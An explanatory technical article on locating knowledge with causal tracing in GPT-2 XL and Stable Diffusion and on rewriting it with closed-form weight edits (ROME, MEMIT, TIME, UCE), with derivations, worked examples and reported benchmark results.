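# Causal tracing and closed-form knowledge editing in text-to-image models

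## What are causal tracing and rank-one editing, and what is inside an image generator?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network carry a given piece of knowledge. Closed-form knowledge editing changes that knowledge by using a formula to compute new values for a weight matrix directly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights over many rounds of training. Researchers developed both methods on language models, which continue a text word by word. From 2023 they applied them to text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate a picture from a written description (the prompt). The methods can be used, for example, to stop a model from imitating a painter's style or to update its picture of a country's president. But an image generator has different parts from a language model, and may not store knowledge in comparable places.

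The image work builds on a result about GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced which internal states mattered when the model recalled a fact, then tested their finding by rewriting facts at the location they had identified.

### Tracing a fact through a language model

GPT-2 XL is a transformer. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of 48 layers. In every layer two components add something to each token's vector. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of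 token $i$ after layer $l$ (its hidden state), then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + m_i^{(l)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

with $m$ standing for the MLP's contribution and $a$ for attention's. The model reads its prediction for the next token off the last token's hidden state in the last layer. One can picture the computation as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the puzzle is which cells of the grid supply that fact.

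A state can contain information that the model never uses, so finding states that correlate with the answer would not show which ones the model relies on. Causal tracing therefore borrows from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique that splits the effect of a treatment by the routes it takes. Suppose patients on a drug also tend to take aspirin. The drug then has a direct effect, through its own mechanism, and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this technique to language models to study gender bias in continuations of prompts such as "The nurse said that". The treatment was a change to the prompt, and the mediators were parts of the network.

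For facts, Meng and colleagues run the model three times. In the clean run they feed in the prompt and store every hidden state. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer, so that the model loses most of its information about which building the sentence concerns and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the restored run they feed in the same corrupted vectors, but at one chosen token and layer they overwrite the hidden state with its stored clean value and let the model compute everything downstream from there. If "Seattle" comes back, that one state was enough to carry the fact past the damage. Writing $P[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, they define a total effect and, for each state, an indirect effect:

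$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

The total effect is the size of the damage, and the indirect effect is the part of it that restoring a single state repairs. Each cell of the grid needs its own run, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 restored runs in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues repeated each trace with ten draws of noise. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes causal methods of this family as the gold standard for localization and as computationally intensive.

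They averaged over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The noise cut the mean probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, an average total effect they reported as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states in two regions of the grid recovered much of that loss. The first region, the final layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected, because the model reads its answer from there. The second, the middle layers at the last subject token ("Needle" here), was a new finding. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss.

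To find out which component was responsible, they restored only the MLP contributions or only the attention contributions. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They restored ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's contribution had a negligible effect, so even the original experiment suggests that information builds up over several layers. They also froze the MLPs at the subject token in their corrupted state while restoring a hidden state below them. Restoring an early hidden state then no longer repaired the answer, though restoring a later one still did. Freezing attention did not have this effect. The natural interpretation is that an early hidden state identifies the subject, and the MLPs in the middle layers turn that identification into facts about it.

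Some prompts differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player" the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" it is "Mitsubishi". The method also depends on the chosen noise level, which Meng and colleagues set at three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. At one standard deviation, the noise did too little damage for any repair to show. Other noise distributions gave much the same map if they were strong enough.

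### Rewriting the fact

Tracing concerns activations, the temporary values that a network computes for one input, so it does not by itself show that a layer's weights store the fact. To test that, Meng and colleagues edited the weights using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

ROME changes the MLP's second matrix, $W$, in one middle layer. The vector that enters $W$ serves as a key $k$, which for the last subject token encodes the subject. The vector that leaves it serves as a value $v$, which encodes what the layer adds about the subject. On this view, an old idea from the 1970s, $W$ is a linear associative memory. Stack all the keys it has ever had to handle as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the matching values as the columns of $V$, and assume that training has found the $W$ that minimizes the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Such a $W$ satisfies the normal equation

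$$WKK^\top = VK^\top .$$

Now suppose that the key $k_*$ stands for the Space Needle and one wants it to produce a new value $v_*$ that leads the model to say "Paris". The edit should disturb everything else as little as possible. So one looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes the same squared error, subject to the exact condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The standard tool for a minimum under an equality condition is a Lagrangian, which adds the condition to the error with a vector $\Lambda$ of unknown multipliers:

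$$L(\hat W, \Lambda) = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives $\hat W KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the normal equation for the old $W$ removes $V$, which nobody knows, and leaves $(\hat W - W)KK^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Write $C$ for $KK^\top$. It is symmetric, and if it is also invertible, one can solve for the new matrix:

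$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the condition $\hat W k_* = v_*$ then fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the desired value $v_*$ minus the old matrix's output for $k_*$. The denominator is a scalar that scales the edit so that the new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. For any key $k$, the edit changes the output by $\Lambda$ times the scalar $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. The matrix $C$ holds the statistics of the old keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the scalar less sensitive to directions that many old keys share.

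$C$ concentrates the change in directions that the old keys use less, as an example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the old keys use the first coordinate more, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and let $k_* = (1,1)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac14, 1)$ and the denominator is $\tfrac54$. The output moves by the full gap for $k_*$, by a fifth of the gap for the key $(1,0)$, and by four fifths for $(0,1)$.

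The change has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector, as *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also points out in applying the same formula to image classifiers. All its columns are multiples of $\Lambda$, so the edit can shift the layer's output only along $\Lambda$, whatever the input.

To compute $k_*$, ROME averages the keys recorded at the last subject token across short texts that end with the subject, using 50 randomly generated openings of two to ten tokens. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "{subject} is a". This search doesn't change the weights. They change only when the closed-form formula inserts the pair $(k_*, v_*)$.

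*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) introduced the rank-one update for a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, before the update was used in language models. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) recounts that a user could pick an object such as a dome and have the network draw a tree in its place. That network was convolutional, and finding the update required iterative optimization. For the plain matrix in a transformer's MLP, the algebra above is enough. Later researchers brought a related method back to images when they applied closed-form editing to Stable Diffusion.

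Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an edit does more than make a model repeat one sentence. It contains 21,919 false statements, each with rephrasings and questions about neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change. In tests of 7,500 statements on GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the false answer more likely than the true one for 100.0% of the statements and 96.4% of the rephrasings. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, against 78.1% before any edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements succeeded for 100.0% of the statements and 87.9% of the rephrasings, but the figure for neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, both the fine-tuned and the ROME-edited models described him as a physician in new contexts. Fifteen volunteers who compared samples found text from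 ROME-edited models a little less fluent than text from models trained with a constrained form of fine-tuning.

ROME edits also worked best at the last subject token in middle layers, which fits the traces, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed. Each edit changes an association in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

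ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method of Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It drops the exact condition and minimizes the summed squared error over old and new associations, which gives the update

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the gap between the new values and what the old matrix gives for those keys, and $C_0$ is the old keys' statistics times a weight that sets how firmly the edit protects them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to that model its overall score was 85.8, against 50.3 for ROME applied fact by fact; ROME had begun to degrade at 32 edits. With only a few edits ROME held up better under rephrasing, probably because of its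 exact condition. MEMIT's advantage partly depends on making the edits in one batch: when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied it one fact at a time, neighbouring facts steadily deteriorated too, though the model lost fewer earlier edits than under ROME. It remains a standard choice, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it to represent all methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

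### The same test on newer language models

The pattern found in GPT-2 XL holds less clearly in other models. Meng and colleagues saw the same site in the larger GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first few layers played a larger role. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the procedure with 100 facts on models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Early MLP layers had large indirect effects in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers did in Qwen-based models, which include the DeepSeek model they feature. The evidence for attention is mixed, though. Freezing those attention layers in their corrupted state barely reduced the indirect effect, and their role reappeared only when Choe and colleagues set the components' outputs to zero.

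Masked diffusion language models resemble image generators more closely than GPT does, because they fill in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces four models, some masked diffusion models and some left-to-right models. All four have the early MLP site at the last subject token and the late attention site at the answer. The peak is weaker in the masked diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predict with equal confidence, so recall in them seems to follow the same route but to be spread more widely.

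Some recent models replace each MLP with a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks of which only a few process any given token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested how narrowly a fact can be located in such models. They restored whole expert blocks at the last token of the prompt, then single experts. In Qwen3-30B, one expert accounted for 51.4% of what its block restored. In Mixtral, the best recurring expert did worse than other active experts in the same layer, and only the pair that the model had selected stood out. Restoring a block can therefore recover a fact that no single expert holds.

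Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a minimal set of layers that can produce the answer, meaning that removing any layer from the set loses it. On 2,000 facts per model, these sets averaged 5.9 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial token vector as a layer. The set skipped at least one intermediate layer in a third of the LLaMA cases and nearly four fifths of the Qwen cases. For about four facts in five, they found an alternative set deeper in the network that could also produce the answer, though it is unclear whether the model uses it in a normal run. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

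On balance, most of these models have subject information at the last subject token, complete by the early or middle layers. Neither the claim that MLPs in particular are responsible nor the claim that a few adjacent layers suffice holds across most of them. An image generator that differs from GPT-2 XL therefore does not necessarily differ from language models in general.

### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

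Given the prompt "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", Stable Diffusion first splits it into tokens, adds start and end markers, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. The tokens then go to the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give similar vectors to an image and its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes the text encoder as a transformer with masked self-attention, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Stable Diffusion's version has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP.

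So this part of the image generator closely resembles GPT-2, although it was trained to match captions to pictures rather than to predict the next word. As in GPT-2, the masking prevents the vector for "Van" from containing anything about "Gogh". The vector for "Gogh", the last subject token, is the first that can represent the painter's full name. Later tokens can also draw on the name, including the padding after the last word, because CLIP does not mask it out, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes. The image network can therefore read something about the prompt from the padding too.

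The image network is a diffusion model, a network that learned to remove noise. In training it received pictures with random noise mixed in, along with their captions, and had to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder, a separate pair of networks, turns an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and can turn a latent back into an image. If $z_t$ is a latent with noise at level $t$, $c$ the sequence of token vectors and $\epsilon$ the noise that went in, training minimizes the average of

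$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To generate a picture, the process starts from a latent of pure random noise. The network predicts the noise in it, an update rule removes some, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps. The decoder half of the autoencoder then turns the final latent into the image. *CoCoNO* (2024) gives a compact account of this loop.

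Stable Diffusion removes noise with a UNet, which shrinks the latent through a series of "down" blocks, passes it through a middle block and enlarges it again through "up" blocks. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count 70 layers of three kinds in the UNet. Residual layers process local image features by convolution. Self-attention layers pass information between different parts of the image. Cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt, and according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) they follow the self-attention layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8.

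Cross-attention works with three kinds of vector. Each place in the image produces a query, computed from the image features there, which expresses what that place is looking for. Each token vector produces a key, which the layer compares with the queries, and a value, which holds what the token passes on when the comparison succeeds. Two learned matrices make them: the key for token vector $c_i$ is $W_K c_i$ and the value is $W_V c_i$. With the queries as rows of $Q$, the keys as rows of $K$ and the values as rows of $V$, the layer computes

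$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{m}}\right), \qquad O = MV$$

where $m$ is the length of a key and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one. A row of $M$ tells how much one place in the image takes from each token. The corresponding row of the output $O$ is the weighted average of the tokens' values. A place where a wheel is forming might give most of its weight to "bicycle".

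Keys and values in cross-attention play different roles from those in ROME. ROME treats a matrix as an associative memory that takes a key as input and outputs a value, whereas cross-attention computes both the key and the value from the same token vector, using two different matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The editing equations still apply because $W_K$ and $W_V$ are also plain matrices that map one vector to another. A token's key and value in a given layer depend only on the text, so for a given prompt they stay the same at every denoising step and for every image. This is why Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) chose to edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

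One more operation comes between the UNet and the picture. Left to itself the network follows prompts loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt by running the network with it and without it at every step and exaggerating the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) + g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\bigr)$$

With $g = 0$, the network uses the prompt as it learned to in training. Larger values push the image away from what the network would produce without a prompt. Some texts, such as *Generative Models* (2026), instead use a weight equal to $1 + g$, so a weight of zero means the network ignores the prompt. A single network can make predictions both with and without a prompt because training sometimes replaces the prompt with an empty one, as *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) proposed. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent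 Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, reports that guidance greatly improves image quality.

### From token probabilities to pictures

Causal tracing does not fit this machine without alteration. In GPT-2 XL the prediction is one number, the probability of "Seattle", and restoring a state raises it or doesn't. An image generator puts out a picture, and something has to judge how far the picture matches the prompt. The usual judge is CLIP itself. It turns the image and the text each into a vector, and the CLIP score measures the angle between them. *CLIPScore* (2021) proposed the measure for rating image captions without human-written captions to compare against. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) states the formula for a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$ as

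$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

which runs from 0 to 2.5. For tracing, Basu and colleagues define the indirect effect of a layer as the absolute difference between the CLIP score of the restored picture and that of the corrupted one, each measured against the original prompt. The corrupted picture is the same for every layer they test, so in practice they simply rank layers by the score of the restored picture.

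A language model produces its answer in one pass through the network, while Stable Diffusion runs its UNet at every denoising step. Restoring a layer at only one step would leave the corrupted prompt affecting all the others, so Basu and colleagues restore the chosen layer at every step. This is a larger intervention than restoring one state in GPT-2 XL, and it cannot show when during denoising a layer matters. They also restore whole UNet layers, because an image feature map has no equivalent of the last subject token.

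Knowledge could also be stored in two networks, the text encoder and the UNet. The text encoder might turn "Van Gogh" into a vector that already describes thick brushstrokes and strong yellows, which the UNet only renders. Or the vector might do little more than identify the painter, and the UNet might add the style. One therefore has to trace each network separately. Basu and colleagues can still trace the text encoder token by token and layer by layer, as in a language model. Only the final measurement differs, because they pass the restored token vectors into an unaltered UNet and score the resulting image with CLIP.

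### Measuring an edit

The measures of a good edit, like the editing methods, come from work on language models. Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit. Generality, which the language-model papers mostly call generalization, is success on related prompts. Specificity is the lack of change on prompts that the edit should not affect. In their paper on MEMIT, Meng and colleagues illustrate these measures with an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. Orgad and colleagues built a counterpart for image generators, a dataset of 147 edits such as changing "A dog" to "A green dog".

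| Measure | Test in a language model | Test in an image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball" | "A dog" should give a green dog |
| Generality | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" should get the same answer | "A puppy" and "A bulldog" should come out green |
| Specificity | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" should keep its old answer | "A cat" and "A fox" should keep their usual colours |

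Edits to a language model can be evaluated from its output probabilities. Under CounterFact's metric, an edit is effective when the new object has become more likely than the old one. An image generator's output also depends on the random starting noise, so Orgad and colleagues generate 24 images for each test prompt, each from different noise. They then use CLIP to test whether each image better matches the source text ("A dog") or the destination text ("A green dog"). The score is the share of images that better match the desired text.

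CLIP makes mistakes in this role, as tests on the unedited model show. When given the destination prompts directly, the unedited model scored 98.1% for efficacy and 94.7% for generality. Its specificity score was only 90.1%, even though nothing had been edited, so a method that scores 90% on specificity may have done no damage. Using CLIP to judge Stable Diffusion is also somewhat circular, because the generator's text encoder comes from the same family of models. CLIP may miss the same distinctions in an image that it misses in a prompt.

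Checking whether an edit has damaged the model as a whole requires measures unrelated to the edited concept. Orgad and colleagues generate images for captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compute the average CLIP score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

Whether a higher or lower CLIP score is better depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase a style, Basu and colleagues look for a low score between the new pictures and the style's name. If the edit updates a fact, the score should fall for the old answer and rise for the new one. Papers also report CLIP scores on different scales. Basu and colleagues report scores around 0.2 to 0.3, while Orgad and colleagues report 31.24 for unedited Stable Diffusion, which looks like the same cosine multiplied by 100. One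 can therefore compare scores between papers only after checking the scale.

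## How does one formula rewrite a concept in the cross-attention layers?

When a prompt leaves out a detail, an image generator fills it in from what it learned in training. Roses come out red, for example, and nearly all CEOs come out male. Orgad and colleagues call such defaults implicit assumptions. Their method, Text-to-Image Model Editing (TIME), edits the model's weights to change one of these assumptions, so that the prompt "roses" produces blue roses. They present it as the first model-editing technique for text-to-image models. It needs only a pair of short texts, with no images or training.

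### A target from a second prompt

TIME uses a source prompt that doesn't specify the attribute ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that does ("a pack of blue roses"). The text encoder turns each prompt into a sequence of token vectors, and TIME pairs each source vector $c_i$ with the destination vector $c_i^*$ of the same word. It discards the vector for "blue", which has no match in the source prompt. The destination vector for "roses" still contains information about "blue", because the encoder computes each token's vector using only that token and the ones before it. The vectors for "a", "pack" and "of" are identical in both prompts because these words come before the change. Pairing them with themselves adds a small requirement that their outputs stay the same.

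The target for each token is the key or value that the old matrix gives to its partner:

$$v_i^* = W c_i^*$$

ROME has to find its target value by gradient descent, whereas TIME computes one with a single multiplication, because the unedited model can already draw blue roses when the prompt mentions them. Since TIME relies on this existing ability, it cannot teach the model to draw anything new. Across the test edits, Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model followed the explicit prompt and how well the edit worked.

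Orgad and colleagues chose which matrices to edit by reasoning from the architecture, without causal tracing. They argued that because keys and values depend only on the text, one change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ applies to every image and every denoising step. This is a good reason to expect an edit there to work, but it isn't evidence that the redness of roses is stored there. Everything the UNet receives from the prompt passes through these matrices, so changing them can turn the roses blue no matter where the association with red arises.

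Some evidence suggests that it arises earlier. In *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2024) took the vectors that CLIP's text encoder assigns to words before its first layer and trained a simple classifier to tell typically red objects from typically yellow ones. It classified 90% of held-out objects correctly. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, but they also changed defaults by training only the input vector of the object's word, which is 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. This had 93.2% efficacy in their tests, against 87.2% for TIME, so the same edit can be made in at least two places.

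### Solving for the new matrix

Let $W$ stand for the key matrix or the value matrix of one layer. TIME looks for the new matrix $W'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W' - W\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term is small when the source tokens produce the destination's keys or values. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries, weighted by a positive number $\lambda$. The matrices are independent of each other in this problem, so all 32 (two in each of 16 layers) can be computed in parallel.

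At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W'c_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^\top + \lambda\,(W' - W) = 0 .$$

Moving everything that contains $W'$ to the left gives

$$W'\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Bigr) = \lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top ,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the solution:

$$W' = \Bigl(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^*c_i^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

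The inverse always exists because no matrix of the form $cc^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue, so adding $\lambda I$ makes every eigenvalue of the sum at least $\lambda$. But Orgad and colleagues found the calculation numerically unstable for $\lambda$ below 0.01.

The relation to ROME shows up when there is only one token to edit. Write the new matrix as the old one plus a change $\Delta$. The equation then becomes $\Delta(\lambda I + cc^\top) = (v^* - Wc)\,c^\top$. Multiplying $c^\top$ by the bracket only rescales it, by $\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2$, so the solution is

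$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wc)\,c^\top}{\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

Setting $C$ to the identity matrix in ROME's formula gives the same expression without the $\lambda$. ROME closes the gap $v^* - Wc$ completely for the edited token, while a one-token TIME edit closes only the fraction $\lVert c\rVert^2/(\lambda + \lVert c\rVert^2)$ of it. TIME also weights all directions equally, whereas ROME weights them by $C$.

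### The edit in two dimensions

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, so that before the edit every vector maps to itself. Let the concept be $c = (1,0)$, its target $(0,1)$, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The gap is $(-1,1)$ and the denominator is 1.1, which gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{1.1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

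The concept now maps to about $(0.09, 0.91)$, ten elevenths of the way to its target. The edit also affects neighbours it did not target. For example, $(0.8, 0.6)$, which points in a similar direction, now maps to about $(0.07, 1.33)$. Its output has shifted by 73% of the distance between the concept's original output and its target. The output for $(0,1)$, which is at right angles to the concept, has not changed.

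How far a vector moves depends on its inner product with $c$. If the edit concerns dogs, this helps with nearby concepts that should also change, such as "puppy", but does harm to those that should stay the same, such as "cat". The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so a weaker edit changes "cat" less but also changes "puppy" less.

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, found the same effect when they applied ROME's formula, including $C$, to cross-attention. They wanted to teach Stable Diffusion to draw a particular object, such as a user's own teddy bear, from a few photographs. The edit also changes any word whose vector has a component along the edited one, and many words in a prompt have one because the encoder mixes information between them. ROME's method finds the target value as if only one token would change,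 and the resulting edit produced corrupted images. Tewel and colleagues therefore added a gate that applies the change only to token vectors sufficiently similar to the edited one. This made the edit more selective, but the layer now needs the gate as well as an edited weight matrix.

### Tests of TIME

TIMED, Orgad and colleagues' dataset of 147 edits, has five related and five neighbouring test prompts for each edit. For the main test they kept only edits that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw. They gave the unedited model the destination wording of the related prompts and required CLIP to match at least 80% of the images to it. That left 104 entries. The results are percentages of images that CLIP matched to the desired text:

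| Measure | Unedited model | After TIME | Unedited model, attribute stated where wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Generality | 12.3 | 69.0 | 94.7 |
| Specificity | 90.1 | 68.3 | 90.1 |

Each edit took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Editing barely changed image quality for ordinary MS-COCO captions, with FID going from 12.67 to 12.10 and the CLIP score from 31.24 to 30.88. The damage was concentrated around the edited concept, as expected from the two-dimensional example. For neighbouring prompts, the share of images that matched the unwanted text rose from a tenth to nearly a third.

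Two later papers repeated the test with fairly similar results. *ReFACT* (2023), which shares two authors with the TIME paper, reports 83.2% efficacy, 64.1% generality and 76.0% specificity for TIME on TIMED, and He and colleagues report 87.2%, 69.9% and 66.5%. He and colleagues also found that editing failed altogether in the larger Stable Diffusion XL with the default $\lambda$ of 0.1. They searched values up to 3,000 and settled on 50, which gave 81.0% efficacy but only 51.4% generality.

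The value of $\lambda$ matters less in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Orgad and colleagues tuned it on eight separate entries. Generality fell only from 67.8% to 62.5% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 100, and was still 33.1% at 100,000. Specificity rose from 65.4% to 74.5% over the whole range. In the one-token formula, $\lambda$ begins to matter only when it is comparable to the squared length of the token vector, so the small drop in generality up to 100 suggests that these vectors are long.

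The evidence for editing both key and value matrices comes from the same eight entries. Changing only the value matrices gave 59.8% generality and 69.4% specificity, while changing the keys as well gave 67.8% and 65.4%. Eight entries are too few to settle which matrices to edit, and researchers still choose differently. Tewel and colleagues think of the keys as controlling where in the picture a word takes effect and the values as controlling what appears there, so they fix the key of a new teddy bear to that of "teddy" and train only its values. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) applies a closed-form update to the value matrices alone, while *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) edits only the keys. The choice of layers also varies. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024)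 solves the same regularized problem only in layers that a localization test has picked out.

For comparison, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder until its output produced the same target keys and values. This took ten minutes per edit and often led to incoherent pictures. Its best harmonic mean of generality and specificity was 52.1%, compared with 66.6% for TIME. However, fine-tuning changed the text encoder rather than the cross-attention layers, so the gap may be due as much to where the edit was made as to the formula.

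TIME did much worse on facts about people. In *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested edits such as making Tim Cook the president of the United States. They also used a stricter test of success, in which an image passes only if its CLIP score for the target is no more than two standard deviations below the average for images the unedited model generates from the target prompt. By this standard, TIME reached 84.5% efficacy on TIMED but 3.5% on their new set of 100 entries about people in roles. Part of the difference may come from the format, because "the president of the United States" and "Tim Cook" share no words to pair up, and Gu and colleagues had to use an adapted version of TIME.

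Gender stereotypes suit the method better because the edit can be partial. The source prompt is "A CEO" and the destination is "A female CEO", but the aim is an even mixture, so the edit should go only part of the way. Orgad and colleagues searched for a separate $\lambda$ for each of 35 professions, from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. They used CLIP to classify the figures as male or female and measured the deviation from an even split on a scale from 0 (half women) to 1 (all one gender). The average deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 4.0% to 35.2% among CEOs, but among teachers it fell from 84.8% to 35.2%, well below an even split.

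These edits also affected one another. Making software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female, and when Orgad and colleagues edited all 35 professions together, the average deviation was 0.48, not far below where it had started. When they combined 82 edits from TIMED in a single calculation, efficacy was 89%, but specificity dropped to 47%. He and colleagues applied TIME edits to one model one after another, and the model eventually produced only noise.

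### Listing the concepts to keep

The penalty in TIME protects the matrix as a whole, and with it every direction equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a preservation set $P$ of concepts whose outputs should stay the same, and minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2 .$$

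The same steps as before lead to

$$W' = \Bigl(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{P} Wc_jc_j^\top\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

UCE changes both the keys and the values. TIME pairs all the words that two prompts share, whereas UCE represents a multi-token concept by its last token, so the vector for "Gogh" stands for "Van Gogh". Meng and colleagues found a subject's information at its last token in GPT-2 XL, but UCE's choice of that position, again, did not come from tracing.

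In terms of the change to the matrix, the formula is

$$W' - W = \sum_E (v_i^* - Wc_i)\,c_i^\top\Bigl(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top + \sum_P c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1},$$

which has the form of MEMIT's update for language models. MEMIT estimates the statistics of old keys from a large sample of text, and UCE computes them from a list that the editor has written. Putting $\lambda I$ in place of the sum over $P$ gives TIME. One can therefore read TIME's penalty as a preservation set too, consisting of one artificial concept for each coordinate of the text vectors.

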